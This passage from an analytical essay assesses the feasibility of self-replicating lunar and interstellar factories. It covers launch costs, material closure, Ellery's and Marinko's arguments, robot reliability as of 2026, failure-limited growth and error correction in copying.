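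The fourfold ratio may be too optimistic. *Are self replicating machines feasible* assumes that delivery to the lunar surface costs $2 million per kilogram, a hundred times as much as delivery to low orbit. A one-tonne seed would then cost $2 billion to deliver. If replication works, that cost would soon be spread over many copies, falling to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery after a thousand copies and $2 after a million.

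Besides launch, there is the cost of developing the machines and paying people on Earth to operate them, which Metzger and colleagues leave out. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) includes hardware development and recommends a crewed outpost to maintain the industry in its early stages. It estimates that the two together would take less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. A government could afford that now, and the expense would be trivial for an economy that doubled every year.

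### What has flown by late 2026

According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX launches more than 80 percent of the mass that reaches orbit and has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023. A 100-tonne lunar seed would need 400 tonnes in orbit at the fourfold ratio, or about two months of launches at SpaceX's average rate over that period.

Much larger amounts depend on Starship, a rocket SpaceX designed so that both stages can be reused. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that it first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and released 26 satellites, although one of the upper stage's six engines shut down during ascent. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that SpaceX has twice reflown a booster but has not yet shown that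 it can prepare either stage for another flight quickly.

The price depends on that reuse. Forethought estimates that a Starship thrown away after one flight would deliver cargo to orbit for about $475 per kilogram. That would fall to $93 if both stages flew ten times and $51 if they flew 25 times. SpaceX has reused one Falcon booster 33 times, but an upper stage comes back much faster and hotter, so Falcon's record is only a rough guide to how many times Starship's upper stage could fly.

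A Starship going to the Moon also has to refuel in orbit, perhaps 14 times according to an expert quoted by Scientific American, which would mean 15 launches for one landing. Even if the ship landed 100 tonnes of cargo, the ratio would be closer to fifteen to one than four to one. SpaceX has not yet refuelled one Starship from another in orbit.

The technology for using local material is much less developed than rockets. In 2008 and 2010, Metzger and colleagues helped test equipment for making oxygen on the Moon at a Hawaiian volcano. On Mars, an instrument aboard NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the thin atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. China plans to test making bricks from lunar soil with its Chang'e-8 lander around the end of the decade. A seed factory would have to turn soil into finished machines, which is much harder than making oxygen or bricks.

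### Orbital data centres and plans for the Moon

Orbital data centres are one possible reason for companies to put a lot of hardware in space within a few years. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that runs AI chips on solar power. The working examples so far are small. Forethought lists Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip, and twelve Chinese satellites that have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

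The announced plans are much bigger. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that SpaceX wants to launch the first satellites of its Starmind system in 2027, each with about 120 kilowatts for computing, and has applied to operate up to a million of them. Wall adds that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. Musk has also talked of building "a self-growing city on the Moon", according to Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*. But in the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX warned that orbital computing and lunar industry are at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability", Reuters reports.

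According to Forethought's analysis, a solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, and it needs no batteries for the night. Cooling is less of a problem than many critics assume, since light carbon-fibre radiators would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, though nobody has flown them at the necessary scale. Broken chips are a bigger worry because no technician can replace them. At the failure rate Meta has seen on the ground, a satellite would lose 38 percent of its computing power in five years.

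Whether orbit is cheaper then depends on launch prices. At $250 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of orbital computing would cost $48 billion over five years, compared with $37 billion to $43 billion on the ground. At $100 per kilogram, the orbital figure falls to $35 billion, but a few wrong assumptions could reverse that narrow advantage. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Will we really put data centers in space* thought Forethought had been too optimistic about failures in orbit and had perhaps left out some of the satellite hardware.

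Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't matter much before 2030 but could house much of the new computing power built in the decade after that. Its slow scenario has about 4 gigawatts in orbit in 2031, and its fast one has up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The fast scenario needs more than 10,000 launches in a year, but as of May 2026 American regulators had approved only 145 Starship launches a year.

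The forecast assumes no transformative AI, so it doesn't apply directly to a world with full automation. Robots that made rockets cheap would make power stations on Earth cheap too. Later, as industry approached Earth's heat limit, moving computers into orbit would also remove their heat from Earth.

Even if Starmind succeeds, it would provide only part of what a seed factory needs. It would give SpaceX a large fleet of rockets and mass-produced solar arrays, but no experience of mining or refining in space, because every satellite would come from Earth. A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would use 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts, about a billionth of the power of a launch-scale swarm.

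### From 100 tonnes to a billion

To grow into a billion tonnes of industry, a 100-tonne seed would have to multiply its mass by ten million, which takes log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23 doublings. If that industry used as much power per tonne as Metzger and colleagues' first set of equipment, it would use about 8 × 10¹² watts, a little under half of what humanity uses now.

If Starship flew 10,000 times a year with 100 tonnes each time, and a quarter of that mass reached the lunar surface, 250,000 tonnes would land every year. At that rate, landing a billion tonnes by rocket alone would take 4,000 years. But a single year of launches could deliver a much larger seed, which would need only 12 doublings to reach that mass.

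| Doubling time | From 100 tonnes | From 250,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| One year | 23 years | 12 years |
| Five years | 116 years | 60 years |

The fast version of Metzger and colleagues' plan is close to the one-year row. Matching the one-month row would take very different machines, because the first set in their plan needs about nine months just to make the parts for one crude copy of itself.

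The published designs are small because they were meant to fit a space agency's budget. After several doublings of industry on Earth, an actor could probably build far more rockets and would have little reason to send only 100 tonnes. If factories double every month, the larger seed saves less than a year, which may not be worth the wait if the rockets aren't ready. It saves 56 years if the doubling time is five years, so the actor would do better to spend several years building rockets first.

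## Making every part from local material

A seed factory keeps growing only as long as it can get every part of the next factory. If a 100-tonne factory contains 2 tonnes of parts that it can't make from local material, its closure is 98 percent by mass. Those 2 tonnes could include every chip, every bearing and all the insulation on the wires. An excavator without bearings seizes up, and a motor without insulation short-circuits. Some essential supplies don't count towards the mass of the machines at all, such as the catalysts that a refinery can't run without but that don't end up in the finished parts. Closure by mass is useful for working out how much a rocket has to deliver, but it is a poor guide to how much engineering remains.

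A replicating probe would probably be a collection of different machines, as *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues, so closure applies to the whole set. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe NASA's 1980 lunar factory, ask whether such a collection can make every kind of part, in the numbers needed, and fast enough. If the factory can't make a part, the designer has to add a machine that can, and that machine may need parts that the factory can't make either. If each missing part adds 0.5 new ones on average, a list of 1,000 missing parts grows to 2,000 and stops. If each adds 0.9, the list grows to 10,000, and at 1 or more it never ends. The list must end somewhere, because industry on Earth makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do so.

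### Enough of every element

Freitas and Zachary also calculate how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For an element *n*, the answer is

*Rₙ* = *Oₙ* / (*Eₙ* × *Iₙ*),

where *Oₙ* is the element's share of the machinery, *Iₙ* is its share of the soil, and *Eₙ* is the fraction that the refinery recovers. If an element makes up 1 percent of the machinery but only 0.1 percent of the soil, and the refinery recovers 93 percent of it, the factory needs about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The factory can extract every element from the same soil, so the element with the highest *Rₙ* sets the total.

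The amount of soil a factory needs to copy itself depends mostly on how many elements its designers use. The NASA design uses 18 and needs 45 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 tonnes. Copying a 100-tonne seed would therefore take 4,500 tonnes of soil with the NASA design and nearly 300,000 with the American mix. Either factory could reach over 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery, so most of the digging is for the last few percent.

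This calculation shows that the Moon has enough of the right elements, but not that a factory could turn lunar silicon into a chip. Freitas and Zachary take their range of 90 to 96 percent closure from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, although it is often cited as a figure for the NASA design. The remainder, which they call "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA design includes a section for making electronics, but Freitas and Zachary present the whole design as a proof of principle with crude numbers.

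### From lunar soil to an electric motor

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has spent years trying to work out how a lunar factory could make its own motors and electronics. The table shows how one part, the steel core of a motor, could be made, mostly with the processes described in *Are self replicating machines feasible*.

| Step | What happens | What the factory must supply or recover |
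|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Machines scoop up and crush soil, and magnets pull out ilmenite, an ore of iron and titanium | Digging blades, crusher jaws, magnet coils |
| Baking | Heating to 700 °C drives off trapped gases | A sealed oven; the gases, including hydrogen |
| Reducing | Hydrogen at 900 °C removes oxygen from the ore, leaving iron, titanium dioxide and steam | Hydrogen, a furnace lining |
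| Splitting water | An electric current separates the water into hydrogen and oxygen | Electrodes; the hydrogen, for the next batch of ore |
| Melting | A solar furnace melts the iron with up to 3 percent silicon | Mirrors or lenses, a crucible, silicon |
| Shaping | An electron beam builds up the part in layers | Metal feedstock, a tungsten filament |
| Finishing | Milling machines cut the part to size | Tool steel with 9 to 18 percent tungsten; the metal shavings |

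Based on atomic weights, making a tonne of iron takes about 36 kilograms of hydrogen, all of which the factory should recover when it splits the water. If 1 percent leaks out, the factory has to replace 360 grams. Ellery puts the hydrogen in lunar soil at about 120 parts per million, so replacing the loss would mean baking a little over three tonnes of soil. This is manageable because the factory already processes far more soil than that to find the ore.

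The core needs insulated wire. Most insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil or gas. Carbon is scarce on the Moon, so Ellery chooses silicone, a plastic with a backbone of silicon and oxygen. Methane and steam from the baked soil react over a nickel catalyst to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which combine into methanol over alumina. Hydrogen chloride turns the methanol into chloromethane, which reacts with silicon over a copper catalyst. Adding water to the product yields silicone oil and releases the hydrogen chloride for reuse. The oil can also lubricate the motor.

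Making silicone this way takes five reactions, three catalysts, and vessels that can hold gas at up to 100 times atmospheric pressure. About a kilogram of hydrogen chloride has to circulate for every kilogram of silicone, so a leak matters much more here than in the iron furnace. The Moon has very little chlorine, so Ellery would send it from Earth as salt. Ellery sees an advantage in this, because people could stop runaway replication by cutting off the salt supply. That's a sensible safeguard near Earth, but a probe at another star would have to find its own chlorine.

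### Motors, vacuum tubes and a 70-kilogram probe

Ellery's wider scheme is designed to keep the list of parts short. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) argues that excavators, pumps, lathes and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors, and that any controller can be built from electronic switches. A factory that can print motors and switches can then make nearly everything else. Ellery also uses the same parts for several jobs. Motors spin flywheels that store energy, and the technology behind the switches also turns heat into electricity.

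The switches are vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. Ellery rules out a chip foundry because it costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes. A tube needs little more than tungsten, nickel, glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Nickel and cobalt are scarce in lunar soil, so the factory would have to look for the buried remains of metallic asteroids. Carbon monoxide can then purify the nickel by reacting with it to form a gas, which breaks down at 230 °C into nickel powder and reusable carbon monoxide.

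Ellery suggests Kovar for the motor coils as well and calls it highly conductive. This looks like a mistake, because Kovar has nearly thirty times the electrical resistance of copper, and a motor wound with it would waste far more power as heat. Aluminium, which is on Ellery's later list of materials, would be a better choice.

The bigger difficulty is computing power. The Nvidia H100 chip that flew on Starcloud-1 contains 80 billion transistors. Replacing each one with a one-watt vacuum tube would require 80 gigawatts of power. Ellery avoids this by wiring tubes directly into small neural networks, and a two-neuron circuit made from ordinary components has steered a desktop robot around obstacles. But a factory without workers needs AI that can work out why a furnace has cracked. It's hard to see how a computer made of tubes could run such AI, so Ellery's factory may be able to make all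 its own parts only by giving up the intelligence that the rest of the scenario depends on.

By 2022, Ellery's group had built an electric motor with 3D-printed parts, but people still did some of the assembly, and the group had not yet printed a vacuum tube. Nearly 100 percent closure, apart from the salt, is the scheme's goal rather than a measured result. Ellery calls the closure conditions "strict and unforgiving", which fits the evidence better than "imminent" in his paper's title.

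*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a probe that relies on some parts from Earth. The 70-kilogram probe mines asteroids and prints copies of its mechanical parts from metal powder mixed with an organic binder. Heating then burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The probe makes 47 kilograms of each copy, or 67 percent, which the paper rounds to 70. The other 23 kilograms, including the computers, sensors, solar cells, optics and power cables, come from Earth, so replication ends when the stock of these parts runs out.

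Their launch costs show that even a small rise in closure can be valuable. At 70 percent closure, the replicating probe becomes cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary probes after about 17 copies, compared with seven copies at 75 percent and four at 90 percent. These figures leave out development costs, which would probably be higher for the replicating probe.

Borgue and Hein thought engineers could launch such a probe by about 2030, but judged that full self-replication was beyond the AI and 3D printing of 2020. Their judgement about AI is out of date, but the one about manufacturing has aged less, because machines able to print solar cells and electronics are heavy, complex and hard to copy. Their probe also couldn't leave the solar system, because it relies on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium for a probe this small to make its own nuclear fuel.

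### A metallurgist's objections

In July 2026, the website Centauri Dreams published *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* by Peter Marinko, a metallurgist with a career in industrial process engineering. Marinko (2026) accepts that physics allows such machines, but he complains that people who write about them usually discuss propulsion or AI at length and then give a single sentence to mining local material and building a copy.

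Marinko starts with separating useful minerals from rock. Mines on Earth do this with water, air and gravity, which an asteroid lacks. Magnets and electric fields might separate the minerals instead, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging dust. Furnace linings are the next problem. A lining has to withstand molten metal, and making one requires a furnace that already has a lining. Chips and insulation are harder still. Glass, ceramics and mica can insulate wires without any carbon, but they are brittle and heavy, and applying them to thin wire requires completely different equipment. A chip factory depends on tens of thousands of specialised supplies, and Marinko says that shrinking it to fit inside a seed "may be the entire problem".

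Marinko also asks for a process flowsheet, which tracks every material into and out of every step, for something as simple as making a finished machine part from asteroid iron without supplies from Earth. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through the furnace problem in this much detail. Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* comes fairly close, since it lists reactions, temperatures and catalysts, but it doesn't add up how much material each step would lose.

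Readers answered many of these points, and Marinko partly conceded several of them three days later. Some carbon-rich asteroids are 3 to 5 percent organic material, so carbon isn't scarce in space, although a factory would still have to concentrate it. One reader asked why insulation has to be inorganic, since a factory with carbon and water can make methane and then use ordinary chemistry. The objection seems right, and Ellery's silicone is an example. Chip packaging is also less of a problem than Marinko suggests, because manufacturers already sell chips for spacecraft in ceramic packages.

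Another suggestion was to melt metal while it floats in a magnetic field, so that it never touches a furnace lining. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, conceded that this would work for the nickel-iron found in some asteroids, though it would take a lot of energy. It wouldn't help with ores such as ilmenite, because the hot gas that removes the oxygen still needs a container. A commenter who had worked in industry thought engineers could solve the lining problem in a decade or two, which Marinko called fair, but nobody had a good solution for making chips.

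AI that can do all mental work should help with much of this. The flowsheets are missing partly because very few people have worked on them, and millions of AI engineers could change that quickly. They would still have to build the furnaces and find out how long the linings last.

Marinko's last objection is that materials age. Solder joints slowly change, metals grow tiny whiskers that cause short circuits, and radiation damages crystals. Engineers have almost no experience of machines running for more than about fifty years, and Marinko assumes a flight of tens of thousands of years. At half the speed of light, however, a probe would reach the nearest star in a little over eight years, far less time than the Voyager spacecraft have been operating. The objection is stronger for distant targets, since a probe at that speed would take 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away.

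Several readers pointed out that self-replicating systems already cover the Earth, since living things build themselves entirely from simple local materials. Marinko replies that life does this with many errors and over a long time. A cell doesn't need to make precise bearings or pure silicon, and liquid water brings it supplies. Most offspring die, and evolution keeps the ones that work. A probe, however, has to build specific machines to specific tolerances within decades.

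This reply is only partly convincing. Bacteria took billions of years to evolve, but a bacterium can copy itself in under an hour with only about one mistake per billion letters of DNA. Engineers could also do the selection on Earth and launch only a working design. Marinko's points about what cells make and where they live are stronger. Bacteria prove that full closure is possible in something far lighter than a grain of sand, but no known organism can build a rocket engine from dry rock in a vacuum.

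### How imports limit growth

In the discussion, a reader proposed a factory that grows by 1 percent a day and so doubles in about 70 days. Marinko answered that if it could make only 99 percent of itself, it would stop when the imported parts ran out. With regular deliveries, it could keep growing, but only as fast as the deliveries allowed. If a factory makes a share *c* of its new machinery locally and receives *I* tonnes of parts a year, the most it can add in a year is

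*I* / (1 − *c*).

At 99 percent closure, imports make up 1 percent of the mass of what is built, so 100,000 tonnes of imports a year limit output to 10 million tonnes a year. Each tonne landed requires four tonnes in orbit, so delivering those imports would take 400,000 tonnes in orbit a year, or 4,000 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each.

| Closure | Most new machinery a year from 100,000 tonnes of imports |
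|---|---|
| 90% | 1 million tonnes |
| 99% | 10 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 100 million tonnes |
| 99.99% | 1 billion tonnes |

Raising closure from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore has the same effect as flying ten times as many rockets.

The limit has no effect while the industry is small. Suppose a lunar industry starts at 250,000 tonnes and doubles every year. With 99 percent closure, it reaches 10 million tonnes after a little over five years. To keep doubling, it would then need to add more than 10 million tonnes a year, but imports limit it to 10 million. It therefore needs another 99 years to reach a billion tonnes. Without the limit, it would need less than seven more.

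Even this assumes that imported parts never wear out. If they last ten years on average, an industry of 100 million tonnes needs all 100,000 tonnes of its yearly imports for replacements, so it stops growing there and never reaches a billion tonnes.

A factory near Earth could get around this limit. If industry on Earth also doubled every year, it could double the number of rockets, and the limit would rise as fast as the lunar industry grew. Designers could also replace the heaviest imports, such as cables and bearings, with local parts first and leave the lightest for last. Chips are well suited to importing because they weigh so little. The silicon in a large AI processor weighs a gram or two, so a tonne of bare processors could equip at least half a million robots. A lunar factory that made everything except chips might therefore grow very large before deliveries limited its growth.

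### No deliveries at another star

A replicator at another star has only the imported parts it brought, so the number of copies it can make is that stock divided by the amount each copy needs. A tonne of spare parts would be enough for 43 of Borgue and Hein's probes. A 100-tonne factory with 99 percent closure needs one tonne of imported parts per copy, so it can build ten more factories if it arrives with 10 tonnes of spares. Three doublings would use seven tonnes, leaving three of the eight needed for a fourth.

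One of Marinko's readers suggested a mother ship that travels from star to star and builds probes that can't reproduce. Marinko likes the idea but points out that it has the same limit, since the ship still carries everything it can't make and stops when that runs out. It could visit many systems, but the number of ships would never grow.

The replicator doesn't need full closure on the day it arrives. It could use a stock of lightweight chips to run its first few million tonnes of industry, which could then build a chip factory. But it has to finish the factory before the chips run out or wear out. Every probe it sends onward will also need a stock as good as its own, so local industry must eventually make all of it.

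The replicator also has to work with rock that nobody has examined up close. Freitas and Zachary stress that a factory aiming for full closure has to match its raw material closely, which is much easier on the Moon because designers have samples. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) notes that astronomers have found the remains of small rocky bodies falling onto several white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, within about 650 light-years of the Sun. These bodies are made mainly of oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like our own asteroids, so a replicator could probably find the material for iron and glass. Insulation may be harder to make because the same bodies are poor in carbon, and the findings don't guarantee a convenient source of chlorine, copper or tungsten.

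An interstellar replicator would tend to be heavier than a lunar seed because it may need chip-making equipment, several ways to refine each important element, and spares for machines that fail before it can make replacements. The seed in Freitas's interstellar design weighs more than four times as much as NASA's lunar seed. A lighter replicator could begin with crude tools, as in Metzger and colleagues' plan, but that plan relied on electronics from Earth until near the end.

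The 30-gram replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations would need full closure, the ability to make all its own parts from local material, at about the weight of a few sheets of paper. Only living things are known to achieve this at so small a mass. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, their upper limit, launching it at the same speed would take about 17 million times as much energy.

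## Running, repairing and copying a factory without people

A factory that can make all its own parts still has to operate without people. Its machines must do the daily work, recover from failures that no designer foresaw, and build successors as good as themselves. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others. A bottling line can run unattended overnight but still need a technician for repairs, and a workshop that can fix anything may still make copies that are each slightly worse than the last.

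### How far away an operator can be

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so an operator on Earth sees events at a distant factory after a delay, and the operator's reply takes more time to get back.

| Place | Signal there and back | What the delay rules out for an operator on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | About 2.5 seconds | Catching a slipping part, working on a moving belt |
| Mercury | 9 to 25 minutes | Guiding any movement directly, stopping a furnace leak |
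| Near-Earth asteroids | Seconds to over half an hour | The same, for most of the asteroid's orbit |
| Ceres, in the main asteroid belt | About 25 to 65 minutes | The same, and any repair that needs hundreds of exchanges in a day |
| Nearest star | About 8.5 years | Any help with a breakdown |

People on Earth can operate a robot on the Moon by moving it a little, waiting for the picture, and moving it again. Soviet crews drove two rovers this way in the early 1970s.

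Engineers on Earth can still diagnose faults when signal delays are longer. After a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, NASA engineers restored the spacecraft in 2024 by moving the chip's code to other parts of the memory. Each exchange of signals took about 45 hours, and the whole repair took five months. A factory on Mercury could get the same kind of help much faster, as long as its machines could put everything in a safe state while they waited. Earth could also send better designs to a factory at another star, but they would take years to arrive, which is too long for an urgent repair such as a cracked furnace.

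### What robots can do by late 2026

Robots already do narrow jobs reliably in places that people have prepared for them. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). An executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot reported a 99.99 percent success rate on an electronics production line, in a talk covered by Dong's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. The executive thought robots would need about 100 million hours of training data to reach 70 to 80 percent on common everyday tasks.

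Robots do worse in unfamiliar settings. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoids from the American company Figure finished 56 percent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. *AIRoA-0* (2026) describes a two-armed system that learned from people using handheld grippers. The task closest to factory maintenance was servicing a robot vacuum cleaner, on which the system scored 73 percent, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, while four rival systems scored between 1 and 14 percent.

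Even a high success rate on each step isn't enough for long jobs. A robot that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has only a 13 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If it could detect and correct nine out of ten mistakes, the chance would rise to 82 percent. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar approach, in which an AI agent directed a robot-control model, checked the result and could try again. Average success on three real tasks rose from 16.7 to 58.3 percent, though the longest task still failed more than half the time.

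A mistake that a robot doesn't recognise can end the job. In November 2026, six AgiBot humanoids completed 1,730 tasks during a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), only four passed the company's assessment. One of the others came across a full rubbish bin, left its route and ended up outside the shop. It is unclear from the reports whether people helped the robots during the shift. That same month, Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift at a car factory, but the company wouldn't say how many, according to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026). Neely advises buyers to ask how often a robot stops, what it does then, and who notices.

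Some factories have gone much longer without people. The Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots, and it has run for up to 30 days at a time with nobody inside. But people deliver the parts and maintain the machines between runs. Engineers have less experience with automated work in space. In 2007, the American Orbital Express mission transferred fuel and a battery between two satellites largely on its own, but engineers had built both satellites for that purpose. In 2024, NASA cancelled a mission to refuel a satellite that was not designed to be refuelled.

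Damon Binder's growth estimates assume robots that can do every job. Binder doesn't think today's systems are close to that, and argues that they lack the intelligence. An AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require them. It wouldn't need very good hands, since people who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook.

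Recent results support this argument better than one might have expected a year ago. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the two best systems at controlling robots are general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, rather than models built specially for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. But Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

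Even a very intelligent controller could be too slow. In tests for *Long-WAM* (2026), one robot-control model took 3.6 seconds to respond, longer than a signal takes to reach the Moon and return. The new model took about a tenth of a second and could pick objects off a moving belt at least 90 percent of the time. An older model's success rate fell from 75 percent to zero as the belt sped up from 3 to 7.5 centimetres a second. A factory would probably need fast, simple controllers for movement and a slower, more capable AI to decide what to do when something goes wrong.

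Binder's examples of remote-controlled machines are weaker evidence about upkeep, because people were available to repair the arms that handled radioactive material and the submersibles that built underwater structures. Full automation on Earth would by definition include such repairs, but a factory on an asteroid would have to make them using only the tools and spares it had with it.

### When something breaks

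NASA's 1980 study group worked out the logic of self-repair. Freitas and Gilbreath describe how a machine can store a description of its own design, inspect its actual structure, list the differences, and repair or replace whatever doesn't match. This works well for a bent arm or a missing bolt but not for a faulty design, since a part that matches the description can still crack in lunar dust. Someone then has to find the cause and change the description.

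This has happened with the robots now in factories. Figure's humanoids moved more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours, or about seven weeks of round-the-clock work. According to Sacra's *Figure AI*, the lessons about reliability mainly concerned the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which the company's engineers redesigned for the next model. An AI that could do all engineering work could presumably do such redesigns too, but it would need test equipment and enough working robots to keep the factory running in the meantime.

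Radiation is an extra problem for chips in space. It slowly builds up trapped charge in their insulating layers, which changes the voltage at which transistors switch, and it knocks atoms out of place in the crystal. A single fast particle can flip a stored bit, or start a short circuit that destroys the chip unless the power is cut quickly. Spacecraft designers often use tougher chips that are many years behind the best ones. The main processor on NASA's Perseverance rover, for example, runs at about 200 megahertz and comes from a 1990s design. A lunar factory could keep modern chips under a few metres of soil, but robots working outside would still need some electronics on board.

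Spares matter most at the start, when the factory has only one or two of each machine. Suppose a seed has 20 machines that it can't do without, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing beyond repair in the first year. The chance that all 20 survive is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. With one spare for each, the seed fails only if both copies of some machine fail, and its chance of getting through the year rises to 82 percent. With two spares each, it is 98 percent, but the seed is three times as heavy. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but dust that ruins a bearing in one excavator will probably ruin the same bearing in the spare.

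### How failures slow growth

Once the industry is large, the average failure rate matters more than the loss of any one machine. If a factory would double every year without losses, but a share *f* of all its machines fails for good each year, the stock grows by a factor of

2 × (1 − *f*)

a year. The last column of the table shows the time needed for 23 doublings, which is what it takes to grow from 100 tonnes to a billion.

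| Machines lost each year | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Time for 23 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1 year | 23 years |
| 10% | 1.8 | 14 months | 27 years |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.1 years | 47 years |
| 50% | 1.0 | Never doubles | Never |
| 60% | 0.8 | Halves every 3.1 years | Never |

A loss of 10 percent a year is realistic for at least some equipment. Forethought's figure for chips in orbit works out at about 9 percent a year.

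The same losses hold back slow growth far more than fast growth. If a factory doubles every month, losing a tenth of its machines each year delays each doubling by less than half a day. If it doubles every five years, the same loss lengthens the doubling time to 21 years. A fast-growing industry can therefore use cheap machines that soon wear out, while a slow-growing one needs machines that last for decades.

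Repairs also take time. If a machine runs for 1,000 hours between breakdowns and then waits 100 hours for repair, it works 91 percent of the time and builds about 9 percent less. *Modeling Self-Replicating Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a simulation that tracks these times and each robot's build quality across a whole colony.

Ellery applies the same condition to probes, which keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the failure rate as fixed. If each generation is a little worse than the last, the failure rate rises until the population starts to shrink.

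### Copying the instructions

A factory's instructions, at least, don't have to get worse with each generation of copies, although some people have argued that a machine can only make machines less complex than itself. A computer stores each bit as one of two levels. When it copies a slightly weak 1, it writes a full-strength 1, so small errors disappear instead of building up. Only an error large enough to turn a 1 into a 0 gets through, and error-correcting codes can catch nearly all of those.

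Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that the instructions for copying a lunar factory would be at most about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, say that spacecraft routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits and that self-replicating machines should aim for one in 10¹⁵. For instructions of 10¹² bits, the routine rate would put about 1,000 wrong bits in each copy, while the target rate would put an error in about one copy in 1,000.

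The simplest way to get there is to keep three copies and take a majority vote on each bit. The vote goes wrong only if two copies have an error in the same place, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Only about one set of instructions in 330,000 would then contain an error, if the copies are damaged independently. Ellery and Eiben prefer codes that need less memory. A standard spacecraft code adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols anywhere in the block. It needs 14 percent more storage, compared with 200 percent more for keeping three copies. The overhead grows in proportion to the amount of checking, while the error rate falls exponentially.

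Ellery and Eiben want this accuracy mainly to stop machines from evolving out of control. They also suggest a built-in limit on the number of generations, like the one that stops most human cells from dividing forever. But perfect copying also preserves mistakes in the design, so if the instructions specify a bad weld, every factory will have it.

### Copying precision

Physical errors are harder to remove. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) explains that a bit is either right or wrong, whereas dimensions drift, materials become less pure and instruments lose their calibration. The instructions may specify a shaft exactly 20 millimetres thick, but the factory can only check this with a measuring tool, which may itself be a copy of a copy.

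Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors could stop self-replicating probes even if their software never changed. Kowald's model gives the first probe a quality of 1 and multiplies this by *q* with each copy, so that after *n* generations it is

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ.

Copying takes longer as quality falls, and stops when quality drops below 10 percent. If each copy loses 5 percent of its parent's quality and the probes hop between stars 5 light-years apart, replication ends after about 45 generations, or about 225 light-years from home. Expansion slows well before then, with the first 100 light-years taking 29,000 years and the next 100 taking another 114,000.

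Kowald calls this a toy model, and the 5 percent is only an example. Any value of *q* below 1 eventually leads to collapse, so the model assumes the decline it is meant to illustrate. Living cells show that the decline isn't inevitable. They build proteins with machinery partly made of protein, yet if that machinery is accurate enough, its error rate stabilizes.

Ellery replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes would protect the instructions and that precise measurement and calibration would protect the hardware. The codes don't address Kowald's concern, which wasn't about the software. Calibration is relevant to it, but Ellery gives calibration one sentence and cites a popular history of precision engineering.

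Calibration can stop measurement errors from building up as factories copy themselves. Suppose every factory makes its measuring tools by copying the previous factory's, and each copy is 2 micrometres too long. After 21 copies the error is 42 micrometres, far too much for a precision bearing. If every factory instead checks its tools against something that doesn't change, the error stays at 2 micrometres however many factories came before.

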